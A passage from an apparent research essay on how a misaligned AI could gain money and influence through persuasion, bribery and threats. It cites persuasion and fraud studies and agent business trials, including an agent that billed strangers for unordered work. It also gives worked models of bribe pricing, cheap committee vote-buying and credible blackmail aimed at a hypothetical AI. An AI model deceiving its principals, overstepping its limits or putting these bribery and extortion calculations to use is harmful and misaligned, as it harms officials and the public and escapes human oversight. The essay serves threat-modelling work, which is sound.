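| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's typing speed and message length. At full speed it wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. So its advantage seems to come from how much it writes rather than from a technique that people haven't discovered. A conversation also doesn't always persuade better than cheaper methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence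 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was more persuasive than campaign videos lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up to the expert study, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. To build on a change of mind, an AI would have to get something more lasting from the person fairly quickly, such as a payment or a promise.

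### Getting people to act

Opinions and actions respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked some participants to support one of eight real campaigns. The conversations made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. They also led people to donate an average of 8p more from a small bonus payment.

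Across models and strategies, the effect on opinions was almost uncorrelated with the effect on signatures. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still added 16 points. The effect on behaviour was also concentrated among people who already sympathised with the campaign. An AI looking for help might therefore do better to find people who partly agree with its cause than to convert opponents, and a dishonest AI could invent a cause that appeals to the people it finds.

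The clearest figure for money comes from the expert study. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and had them chat for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Participants could then give any of the £1 to that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 to divide, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how they divided it.

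So ten minutes of fundraising by an AI that outperformed professionals was worth about 21p. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2 for those ten minutes, so an AI that had to pay people for their time at that rate would lose almost £1.80 on each conversation. The £1 limit lowers the figure, and we can't tell what the AI would have raised with a higher one. But the money was a windfall and went to a famous charity, whereas an AI raising money for itself would have to persuade people to send their own money to a stranger.

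In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how they would divide a larger sum, a £97 lottery prize, between themselves and a malaria charity if they won it. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to it, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

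The AI in this experiment had no instructions to raise money, and it mostly went along with what people already intended. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what an AI could do if it were trying to get money. It does show that people can trust an adviser a great deal and still do what they had already planned.

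### A week of friendship

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a scammer befriends or courts a victim by text for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) tested whether an AI could do the befriending. For a week, 22 volunteers each chatted on WhatsApp with a human and an AI agent, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

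That is a bigger gap between AI and people than in any of the short chats, but the sample is tiny. Another ten volunteers had dropped out, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners had only six hours of training. Nobody had to pay anything, and everyone had signed up to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, whereas a stranger can ignore an unexpected message.

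Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people from inside romance-baiting operations, many of them trafficked workers. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior specialists then took over to extract the money. All 34 insiders asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT, for example to translate messages and draft replies. None described an AI running the whole fraud, and they said trafficked labour was still cheaper.

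Long false friendships can bring these gangs a lot of money. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and according to Gressel and colleagues, criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years. In 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, estimated what AI agents outside anyone's control might earn from business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. Agents that took 5% of that market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The same share of the romance-baiting money would be more than $900 million a year.

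The 5% is the weak point, because we can't infer a newcomer's share from the size of the market. Later evidence is mixed. The WhatsApp experiment suggests that AI could do most of the chatting at least as well as people do. Gressel and colleagues report that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of perpetrators, so the exposure rate for this kind of crime can be very low. But the gangs already use AI, and they also have fake trading sites, money launderers and protection from local officials, which a rogue AI competing with them would lack.

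### What agents have earned

Agents that have tried to earn money openly have done badly. For *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had three leading models start five businesses each. All fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and a bank account, and that together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent very little and so had the smallest average loss.

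The rules banned unsolicited messages, so these agents couldn't try to talk strangers into buying. They relied on Google Ads, and Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial that gave seven agents $300 each, an unlocked computer, 72 hours and the freedom to write to anyone. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from outside customers. One agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, reached its email provider's sending limit and began sending invoices instead, billing strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. After people complained, Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices. Another agent pestered job seekers so persistently that one of them started a public discussion about it. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, also from Bottleneck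 Labs, describes an earlier 24-hour trial in which an agent took over an existing phone app with 61 users and finished with 66 users and no new revenue.

The Qwen agent did have one success, when it got a stranger to recommend its service on social media in return for a free software check. This is a small example of getting help through persuasion and inducement without needing money.

Although 2,797 emails produced no sales, the true rate could still be as high as about one sale per thousand, so an agent that could send millions might earn something. But email services limited or blocked some of these agents long before they could send that many. Three days is also too short to build most businesses, and an agent might do better with a year. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), business was apparently brisk at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs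 handed to an agent called Mona. However, Andon Labs had signed the lease and provided the budget, and people walk into cafés without being contacted first.

Most of these agents had trouble finding anyone who would listen. The persuasion experiments avoided that problem because the researchers recruited people to talk. The researchers who ran the petition experiments suspect that getting people to engage is the main bottleneck for AI influence over behaviour, and the business trials fit that view.

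### Trust in a useful adviser

An AI that people consult every day already has an audience. The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues from this that people will believe a powerful AI because believing it has served them well before, and that a salesman's eloquence will matter little.

The essay's main example is a politician whose AI suggests that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician once ignored the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI makes the new claim in the same helpful tone it has used for many true ones. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to support the claim, but the AI has shaped both. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest arguments it can find. It may not need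 to lie much, since it can choose which true things to mention.

Somebody might expose the deception, especially the adviser, but the essay argues that the AI also filters what the politician reads, and that people rarely give up a belief that everyone they trust shares. Officials who distrust their AI would work more slowly and might lose out to rivals who don't. Another AI could raise the alarm, but it might be colluding with the first or never see the evidence. This scenario assumes that AIs outperform people at every kind of remote work and that nobody takes precautions. Even then, the essay argues only that AIs could talk most people into something slightly crazy, and it expresses doubt that they could make anyone believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

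None of the experiments above tests this directly, because nobody in them had relied on an AI for months before it misled them. Some of the results support parts of the argument. Participants in the expert study could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were wrong. Their sense that it had lied or made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. The fading of persuasive effects would also matter less with an adviser who can repeat the point every day. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But it also cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

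The lottery experiment fits the argument less well, because people trusted the AI without being swayed by it. But it was a weak test, since they spent only four minutes with an adviser that mostly agreed with them. A stronger objection is that people trust advisers on particular subjects. A politician who has learned to rely on an AI's budget forecasts has no similar reason to send it money.

The AI could avoid this problem by never asking for anything for itself. The housing company's agent might recommend a dozen sound suppliers and one whose owner does the agent favours, and the company would routinely pay the bills. This seems a more realistic danger than a brilliant speech. But the agent can only make such recommendations because the company gave it the job, so it would not have made this gain through persuasion alone.

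### A plausible first gain

An AI without such a job that relied on small gifts from strangers, at 21p each, would need about 470,000 ten-minute conversations to raise £100,000. A large AI system could hold that many conversations, but it would have to find as many people willing to talk to it and then send it money. By contrast, romance-baiting can take £100,000 from a single victim.

A few devoted helpers therefore look more promising than a crowd of small donors. They can also make phone calls or introduce the AI to friends, and having several of them guards against the early bad luck in the growth model. But a week of friendly messages has so far got about ten volunteers to install a free app, and the romance-baiting scams that take people's savings are run by organised gangs.

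An influential patron would be worth far more than either, since one executive who routinely approves an AI's suggestions may control more money than thousands of donors would give. But there is much less evidence that an AI could win over such a patron from outside. The people in the experiments were mostly online survey participants with little at stake, whereas an executive has colleagues and auditors, and gets many other requests for money.

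A reasonable guess is that an AI starting with only words might get a handful of people to like it, do it small favours and give it a few thousand pounds in total over several months. It might also get nothing for a long time. A few thousand pounds won't buy much computing power, but it could pay for a modest bribe if the AI found a clerk willing to take one.

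## What can bribes buy, and why do they fail?

A few thousand pounds can buy more as a bribe than as ordinary spending, because the person who takes the bribe is selling something that belongs to someone else. A town hall's planning files might be worth millions to a property developer, but the clerk who can copy them doesn't own them. The price the clerk asks depends much more on the clerk's risk and conscience than on what the files are worth.

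Besides information, insiders can sell leniency and decisions, such as a permit or a vote. Freidin, Schmelz and Fischbacher (2023) distinguish collusive bribery, in which a guilty person pays to avoid punishment, from harassment bribery, in which an official makes an innocent person pay to avoid it. A misaligned AI would have more use for the collusive kind, for example to pay off an investigator who holds the clerk's emails.

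### When an official accepts

Economists usually treat taking a bribe as a gamble. Olken, in *Corruption*, a lecture for economics students, writes out a version that comes from Gary Becker and George Stigler. An official earns *w* in the job and would earn *v* elsewhere. If the official takes a bribe *b*, there is a probability *p* that somebody detects it, and the official then loses both the bribe and the job. On average, taking the bribe pays if

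pv + (1 − p)(b + w) > w

The condition needs two more costs. Let *F* be what the official would pay to avoid a fine or prison, and *m* the moral cost, meaning the sum that would make up for a bad conscience. The official then accepts if

b > [p(w − v + F) + m] / (1 − p)

Suppose the clerk's job is worth £120,000 more than the next best one over the rest of a career, F is £30,000 and m is £500. If the chance of detection is 2%, any bribe above about £3,600 is enough. At 10%, the bribe must exceed about £17,200, which is probably more than an AI could raise by persuasion alone. For many clerks, m is so high that no realistic bribe would work. The AI needs only one clerk who would take a small bribe, but it can't identify that clerk without asking, or at least hinting.

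*Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) reviews the research and finds strong evidence that corruption responds to incentives. It also finds that anti-corruption policies often lose some of their effect as officials find ways around them. Economists have also tested the effect of pay outside the laboratory. They had an exam candidate offer graders money for better marks, and better-paid graders were less likely to accept.

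The chance of detection can depend on how common bribery is. Where hardly anyone takes bribes, a corrupt clerk stands out and colleagues may report the bribery, so bribes stay expensive and rare. But people have little reason to look for bribery when nearly everyone takes part. Starting in an office that is already corrupt would be cheaper for an AI, although its rivals may also find the files there easier to buy.

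### A contract that no court enforces

A clerk bribed by an AI to send it files can take the money and send nothing, and the AI can't sue. If the clerk sends the files first, the AI can refuse to pay. Lambsdorff (2009), in *Making corrupt deals*, begins a chapter on how to make such deals harder by quoting an October 1985 horoscope for Virgos from the *Hindustan Times*: "If paying a bribe to anyone, see that the job is done." Samuel and Mishra (2012), in *Corruption and hold-up*, describe the same problem with licences, where an official can take a firm's bribe and still refuse the licence.

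Repeated dealing helps, because someone who cheats loses the later deals. Suppose the AI pays £500 in advance for each file, and supplying one costs the clerk £400 in risk, effort and guilt. The clerk makes £100 on each deal that goes to plan, but could save £400 today by pocketing the money and doing nothing. If δ is the chance that each deal leads to another, the clerk can expect δ/(1 − δ) more deals, and does better by supplying the file if

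100 × δ/(1 − δ) > 400

This requires δ to be above 80%, but 40% is enough if the AI pays £1,000 per file. An AI whose developer might replace it next month would therefore have to pay more than a briber who will obviously be around next year. Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief in the 1990s, had that advantage and paid politicians and judges month after month.

Repeating the deal works only as long as nobody knows which deal is the last. If both sides know, the clerk has no reason to supply the final file, so the AI has no reason to pay for it. The same reasoning then applies to the deal before it, and so on back to the first.

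Paying half in advance and half on delivery limits what either side can lose, but the AI may still withhold the second half. A reputation for paying would give it a reason to pay, as would a broker who hopes to do more business with both sides. Samuel and Mishra note that firms often use middlemen for this purpose. Corrupt partners can also use a legal relationship as cover. For example, a company that hires a politician's law firm can pay the bribe through the fees, and can take its business elsewhere if the politician doesn't deliver.

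Governments can deliberately make bribes less reliable. Lambsdorff, in *Deterrence and Constrained Enforcement*, compares two policies. One uses high penalties and a high risk of detection, perhaps with leniency for people who report themselves. The other punishes officials only mildly for taking a bribe in advance and lets them keep the money, which tempts them to take the bribe and do nothing in return. A briber who knows this will be less willing to pay. The second policy seems well suited to deterring an anonymous AI, which has few ways to make an official keep a promise, though governments would find it awkward to explain to the public.

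### Winning a vote for almost nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that a committee can be cheaper to bribe than one person, so an AI that can barely afford to bribe one clerk might still be able to afford a committee. In Dal Bó's example, three neighbours vote on whether to sell a shared green space to a developer, but the result also holds for larger groups.

Suppose five councillors vote on a measure that needs three votes, and each of them will lose the equivalent of £10,000 if it passes. Without a bribe, they would all vote no. A briber privately promises each of them £11,000 for a decisive yes vote, meaning the measure would have failed without it, and £1 for any other yes vote. The table shows what one councillor gains or loses.

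| Yes votes among the other four | If the councillor votes no | If the councillor votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | £0 | +£1 |
| 2 | £0 | +£1,000 |
| 3 or 4 | −£10,000 | −£9,999 |

Voting yes is better in every row, so all five councillors vote yes. No single vote is then decisive, so the briber pays £5 in total for a decision that costs the councillors £50,000. An official making the same decision alone would have wanted at least £10,000.

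The councillors can't save themselves by talking it over, because each still gains by voting yes whatever the others promise. They would need a binding agreement to punish anyone who did, and Dal Bó suggests that political parties can provide one. Other details also change the price:

- If the briber can only offer a fixed sum for each yes vote, it has to compensate three councillors in full, which costs about £30,000. A secret ballot has much the same effect, because the briber can't see whose vote was decisive.
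- If the measure needs all five votes, every yes vote is decisive and the price is about £50,000.
- If each councillor also suffers a £4,000 loss from voting yes, through guilt or angry constituents, the briber has to pay about £20,000.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) find in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* that the cheapest way to bribe a committee is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority of its members. Small bribes are enough because each member expects the measure to pass anyway. Buying votes costs less when the committee is larger or voting is open, and more when the members differ from one another or the rules require a larger majority.

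This works only if the councillors believe that the briber could and would pay. If exactly three of them vote yes, all three votes are decisive and the briber owes £33,000, though it will almost certainly never have to pay this. In an earlier version of the paper, Dal Bó (2000) points out that, oddly, a briber who looks rich pays less. Dal Bó mostly assumes that bribers keep their promises, and justifies this with the example of a big corporation that deals with one legislature after another and wants to protect its reputation.

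An unknown AI has no reputation to lose by breaking a promise. If the councillors think it will pay with probability *q*, a decisive yes vote pays only if q × £11,000 is more than £10,000, so they must be at least 91% sure. If they are only 10% sure, the AI would have to promise each of them more than £100,000, and such a large promise from a stranger would be even harder to believe. An AI with £3,000 could prove that it has the money, but this is far too little to back either promise.

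The AI could try to persuade each councillor that the measure will pass anyway, so a yes vote does no harm and might earn a small reward. This would take much less money but much more persuasion. Five people who see each other every week would also have to believe what a stranger tells them about one another. If each has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, there is a 41% chance that at least one will.

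### Bribery in the laboratory

In theory, corrupt deals that can't be enforced should fall apart. Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner tested this in *An Experimental Bribery Game* (2002). They put 108 people, mostly students, into fixed pairs for 30 rounds at a laboratory in Bonn. One person in each pair played a firm and the other an official, but the instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery.

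In each round, the firm could offer the official up to 9 talers, a play currency that the researchers later exchanged for cash. The firm paid a fee of 2 talers to make an offer. If the official accepted, the researchers tripled the payment to reflect that money usually matters more to an official than to a firm. The official then chose between an option that gave each player 36 talers and one that gave the firm 56 and the official 30. If the firm paid 6 and the official chose the second option, both ended the round with 48. But nothing obliged the official to choose it, and purely selfish players would never have paid a bribe.

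Each pair played under one of three sets of rules.

| Rules | Average offer (talers) | Rounds in which the official favoured the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Favours affect only the pair | 4.58 | 65% |
| Each favour also costs 16 other players 3 talers each | 4.52 | 65% |
| The same, with a small risk of a severe penalty | 2.93 | 43% |

So people often kept corrupt bargains that nobody could enforce, and harming the other players made no noticeable difference. Abbink and colleagues found that bribes and favours increased over roughly the first ten rounds, stayed steady, and dropped sharply at the very end, when neither player had future deals to protect. Firms also paid more after a favour than after a refusal. This suggests that repetition mattered, but every pair played 30 rounds, so the experiment can't show how much less bribery there would have been between strangers who met once.

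Under the penalty, each payment an official accepted carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. Accepting one in each of 30 rounds carried a total risk of 8.6%. Players who exchanged 6 talers and a favour every round would earn at least a third more than honest ones, so anyone who cared only about average earnings should have taken the risk. Offers nevertheless fell by about 35%, and officials turned down more of them. When Abbink and colleagues later asked participants to estimate such cumulative risks, 24 of the 27 who gave usable answers guessed too low more often than too high.

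A small chance of disaster can therefore deter people more than the acceptance condition predicts, even when they underestimate that chance. The clerk's price may be well above £3,600. But these students risked at most an evening's earnings, and they knew their partner would be there for all 30 rounds. A clerk who gets an email from a stranger doesn't know how big the risk is or whether there will be a second payment.

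Letting people report bribery can increase corruption. In an experiment by Schikora, pairs played a bribery game for ten rounds, and in some versions players could blow the whistle. When reporting led to punishment for both sides, corruption rose because players could retaliate against a partner who had cheated. The number of honest transactions also rose, because reporting protected clients from officials who took advantage of them.

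### When the briber is an AI

When one person bribes another, both usually risk punishment, and each can ruin the other by reporting the bribe. An AI can't go to prison, and a report from the clerk harms it only if somebody traces the emails to the right system. The clerk therefore bears most of the risk and has little to threaten the AI with, which is a reason to ask for more money or to refuse. Once the clerk has accepted, though, the AI can threaten to reveal the bribe with little risk to itself.

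An AI can also approach many people at once. Suppose 5% of clerks would accept a bribe and 10% of those who refuse would report the offer. If the AI asks one clerk at a time and stops at the first report, it has about a one-in-three chance of finding a willing clerk first. If it writes to a hundred clerks on the same day, it can expect about five acceptances, but also nine or ten reports. Perhaps nobody will connect the reports if they go to separate town halls, but a single fraud unit that received them all could compare the offers and look for the clerks who accepted.

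Those reports can also lead a bank or cryptocurrency exchange to freeze the account, which stops the payments the five willing clerks are waiting for. The clerks then have less reason to keep their side of the bargain and more reason to protect themselves by talking. A frozen account might be only a setback for a human briber with cash and friends.

Reputation is the problem an AI could most easily solve, given time. The year of paid evening typing that made the clerk dependent on the income would also show that the AI pays on time. But a year of typing costs much more than a £3,600 bribe, so the AI could do this with only a few people and would lose much of the advantage of being able to write to hundreds.

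### AI agents that offer and take bribes

In 2026, several research groups let AI agents bribe one another in simulated institutions. In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games in which five agents each received 10 points a round and could put some into a shared pot that benefited everyone. One agent, the leader, could fine the others. The others could pay the leader privately, but the leader could take the payment and fine them anyway.

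OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was usually more lenient towards agents who offered it money. When it was the leader and pursued only its own earnings, it fined agents who contributed nothing an average of 7.7 points if they had offered it no money and 1.8 if they had. Even when instructed to put the group's earnings first, it fined them 2.3 and 0.7 points respectively. Agents who escaped punishment this way usually offered money again in the next round. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely offered bribes and tended to punish those who did, although its fines were often so heavy that the group lost out.

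The researchers also added a player that never contributed and offered the leader one point each round. With Luna agents, this player reduced the group's earnings by 15–19%. When everyone could see past offers and fines, the loss grew to 20–26%. Disclosure may have backfired by showing the other agents that bribery worked, since they made more offers of their own in two of the three versions. But the researchers had instructed every agent to maximise its own earnings, and no rule in the game prohibited the payments. A Luna agent might behave better in a job where bribery was clearly a crime.

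AI agents are less reliable when a deal takes longer to complete. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had groups of five agents elect a manager who could reward or punish them. When the job came with a salary, five of the six models privately offered favours for votes, including three that had never done so when it was unpaid. The sixth, GPT-4o, never did. The agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace from start to finish. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. Being able to write clear agreements evidently doesn't solve the enforcement problem for AI agents, though the study used older models and ran each setup only five times.

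The design of an institution can matter as much as the model. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave AI agents posts in three imaginary systems of government and used another model to check the transcripts for corruption. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abused its authority or traded favours in 60% of runs under a federal system, but in none under a system with more collective oversight. One small Qwen model did so in every run under all three systems. These behaviours include more than bribery, and the results may partly reflect how the simulation resolved disputes between agents.

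None of these experiments had an AI bribe a person, so they are weak evidence about whether the housing agent could win over the clerk. They are more relevant if the clerk is also an AI. Governments have begun to use AI in procurement and compliance, and in 2025 Albania appointed an AI system as a minister to tackle corruption. An AI official has no career to lose and no fear of prison, so most of the acceptance condition no longer applies. Money may not tempt it either, unless it has goals that money would serve. Whether it refuses a bribe then depends on its training, which every copy of the model shares. An offer that works on one copy may therefore work in every office that uses the model.

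## When does a threat work?

Someone offering a bribe has to pay when it succeeds, but someone making a threat usually has to act only if it fails. If the councillor votes as the housing company's agent demands, the agent never has to publish the planning file. This makes threats attractive to an AI with only a few thousand pounds. But for the threat to work, the councillor has to believe that the agent would publish the file after a refusal and stay silent after a favourable vote. Both are hard for a stranger to prove by email.

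### The bank teller's calculation

In December 1958 a woman in a New York bank passed a teller a note demanding money. She threatened to throw a glass of what she claimed was acid in the teller's face, and the teller handed over $3,420. Three months later the economist Daniel Ellsberg discussed the robbery in a public lecture, which the RAND Corporation later printed as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He treated coercion as a game in which the victim can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish the victim or not.

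The mathematician Casselman illustrates the game with numbers in *Daniel Ellsberg and the Science of Extortion*. Complying does the teller 20 units of damage. Resisting does 100 units if the woman throws the acid and none if she doesn't. The expected damage from resisting is therefore 100 times the chance that she throws it, and the teller should comply if that chance is above one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the *critical risk*. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) applies the idea to nuclear war, where the critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between waiting and striking first.

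In general, let *q* be the chance, in the target's opinion, that the threatener will punish a refusal. Let *L* be the loss from the punishment and *C* the cost of complying. The target yields if

q × L > C

and the critical risk is C/L. If exposure would cost the councillor the equivalent of £200,000, and voting as the agent wants would cost £50,000, the councillor yields if q is above 25%.

The teller might well have guessed that q was low. In InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), the economist Tim Harford points out that the woman would have gained nothing by throwing acid and would have faced a longer prison sentence. When police arrested her during a later robbery, her glass contained tap water. But the money belonged to the bank, so the teller lost very little by handing it over, and even a small chance of injury was reason enough to comply.

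The same is true of many people whom an AI might want to coerce. A clerk who copies a file gives away the town hall's property, and most of the harm from a bad planning decision falls on the public. If facing awkward questions about the vote would be only as bad for the councillor as losing £5,000, the critical risk is 2.5%. Banks dealt with this problem by installing locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

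### Why silence is hard to sell

In Casselman's version of the game, the teller loses 20 units by complying, whatever the robber does next. That assumption is reasonable for a robber who takes the money and leaves. But a blackmailer still has the secret after the victim pays, can publish it or ask for more, and has no way to prove that every copy of a file has been deleted.

Let *r* be the chance, again in the target's opinion, of suffering the loss even after complying. The expected cost of complying is then C + r × L, so the target yields only if

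(q − r) × L > C

When r is 0.3, the councillor yields only if q is above 55%, instead of 25%. The table shows how quickly the agent loses power as the councillor grows less sure it will stay silent. The last column gives the most the agent could demand from a councillor who is 80% sure it would punish a refusal.

| Chance of exposure after complying (r) | q needed for a £50,000 demand | Largest demand if q is 80% |
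|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 25% | £160,000 |
| 0.3 | above 55% | £100,000 |
| 0.6 | above 85% | £40,000 |
| 0.75 | impossible | £10,000 |

Only the difference between q and r matters, so a blackmailer gains nothing by seeming more dangerous in general. If an alarming email makes the councillor think exposure is 20 percentage points more likely whether or not they comply, they have no more reason to comply than before.

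The risk of further demands works in much the same way. *Money Or Reputation* (Leppämäki, 2025) models a blackmailer who cannot commit to leaving the victim alone after being paid. Blackmail can still succeed in this model, but the victim has to pay a premium that makes silence worth more to the blackmailer than taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, show why the blackmailer's own interests matter. They assume that the threatener can carry out the threat only once, as with publishing a secret, and cannot make a binding promise to carry it out or to hold back. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the victim has no reason to believe it and pays nothing. If the threatener would gain by carrying it out, the victim believes the threat but has no reason to expect silence after a single payment.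 Continuing payments can solve this second problem, because publishing would end them. This solution fails if both sides know which payment is the last, for the same reason that a series of bribes does.

Suppose a rival developer would pay the agent £20,000 for the councillor's secret, and the councillor pays the agent monthly to keep it. If there is a 90% chance each month that the arrangement lasts another month, the agent can expect nine more payments, and each must be at least about £2,200 to make silence the better choice. If the company might replace the agent at any time, and the chance of lasting another month is only 50%, the agent can expect just one more payment, so each must be at least £20,000. An AI with an uncertain future would therefore have to demand much larger payments before the councillor could believe it would stay silent, and the councillor would be less likely to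 pay them.

### Why carry out a threat that has failed?

A threat to publish a secret is believable when the person making it would profit from publishing. The agent in the original story has no buyer for the file and only wants the councillor's vote. Once the councillor has refused, publishing would not win that vote, and the agent could no longer use the secret as a threat. It might also start an inquiry into how the file left the town hall, which could lead to the bribed clerk and then to the agent.

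The economist Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described making a threat work as a problem of commitment. In many threats, such as a threat to ram a car that won't give way, the threatener doesn't want to do the harm even if the target refuses. The threatener would still like to be bound to do it, because a target who was certain of the harm would give in and the harm would never happen. The difficulty is giving up the freedom to back down and letting the target see that it is gone.

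A reputation for carrying out threats can make a new threat credible. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to sue over a small claim more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the company has to think of all its future claims. But a threat only builds this reputation if other people can see both the demand and what happened afterwards. This is hard for blackmailers, who have to keep their demands private. If the agent had exposed another councillor last year, the newspapers would probably have reported a scandal without knowing that a refusal had caused it.

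Presenting a different invented person to each intermediary protects the AI by keeping it anonymous, but it also makes the AI's threats less believable, because none of those invented people would have any past threats to point to.

Schelling suggested that a threatener could instead build a reputation with the target by dividing one large threat into small ones. A government that threatens to end all aid to an ally may seem to be bluffing. If it cuts the aid slightly after each misuse of funds, the ally soon learns to expect the next cut. A threat to reveal a secret is harder to divide, because once a newspaper knows that a councillor owns part of a building project, it can find out the rest by itself.

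A threatener can also give up control. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver speeds up until stopping is impossible, and the other driver has to yield. An AI might try to imitate this with software that automatically releases a file on a certain date. But the AI must be able to stop the release if the councillor complies, so it could also stop it after a refusal. The councillor cannot inspect the software, and a release that could happen by accident increases r.

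Another remedy is to appear irrational. Schelling remarked that a man at the door who threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Ellsberg also listed real or apparent irrationality as a way to make a threat believable, and thought Hitler had benefited from the real kind. His other three ways were to bind oneself irrevocably, to put up something one would forfeit by backing down, and to make the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do. People know so little about how a misaligned AI would behave that it might seem unpredictable without trying. But an unpredictable blackmailer may also publish after being paid, so appearing irrational tends to raise r along with q.

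### Where allies help

Schelling's remaining remedy is to hand the threat to someone else, whose pay or business reputation depends on carrying it out. Allies could make an AI's threats much more credible in this way. The agent may have nothing to gain from exposing the councillor, but a rival candidate for the same seat has a lot to gain. If the candidate holds a copy of the file, the councillor can be almost certain that refusing will lead to exposure.

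But the candidate would also like to publish after the councillor has complied. A better ally would have a reason to punish refusals and an equally good reason to spare people who comply. A gang running a protection racket has both. If it collects from every shop in a street, it needs the other shopkeepers to see what happens to one who refuses, and it would lose its income if it burned down the shops that paid. An AI with one or two unwitting helpers lacks an ally with incentives like these.

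An AI would usually need allies to carry out threats other than exposure. It could in principle threaten exposure without helpers, because it only has to send the secret to the right person. Physical harm requires someone to commit a violent crime, and that person may refuse, demand a lot of money or talk to the police. Serious economic harm usually requires an institution, such as an employer that can dismiss the target or a bank that can call in a loan. An AI skilled at hacking could do some economic harm directly by damaging computer systems, but then its leverage would come from hacking rather than persuasion.

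The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* lists conditions that favour extortion, including a threat that would hurt the target much more than the threatener. Exposure often meets this condition, since sending an email takes almost no effort. But the threatener can use this threat only once, and the target can't be sure what will happen after paying.

The clerk who took out a bigger mortgage after a year of paid evening typing faces an unusually credible threat. The agent would save money by ending the work, so the clerk has good reason to believe it would do so. The clerk can also see why the agent would keep paying somebody who cooperates. So q is high and r is low, even if the agent has no allies or secrets to use. The loss is limited, though, because the clerk can look for other evening work.

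### Silver or lead

Drug cartels in Colombia used to ask judges and other officials "*plata o plomo?*", silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, worked out why the two so often come together. An official who accepts gets the bribe but bears the cost of complying, which may include guilt and the risk of prison. An official who refuses suffers the threatened harm. The official therefore accepts if

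bribe + threatened harm ≥ cost of complying

Suppose complying would cost an official £100,000. Without a threat, the bribe has to be at least £100,000. If the official expects £60,000 of harm for refusing, a bribe of £40,000 is enough. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why lobbyists spend so little compared with what they can gain from politicians.

A similar calculation applies to the clerk who would want about £17,200 for a file when the chance of detection is 10%. A threat that the clerk values at £12,800 would lower the price to £3,000, which an AI might have been able to raise.

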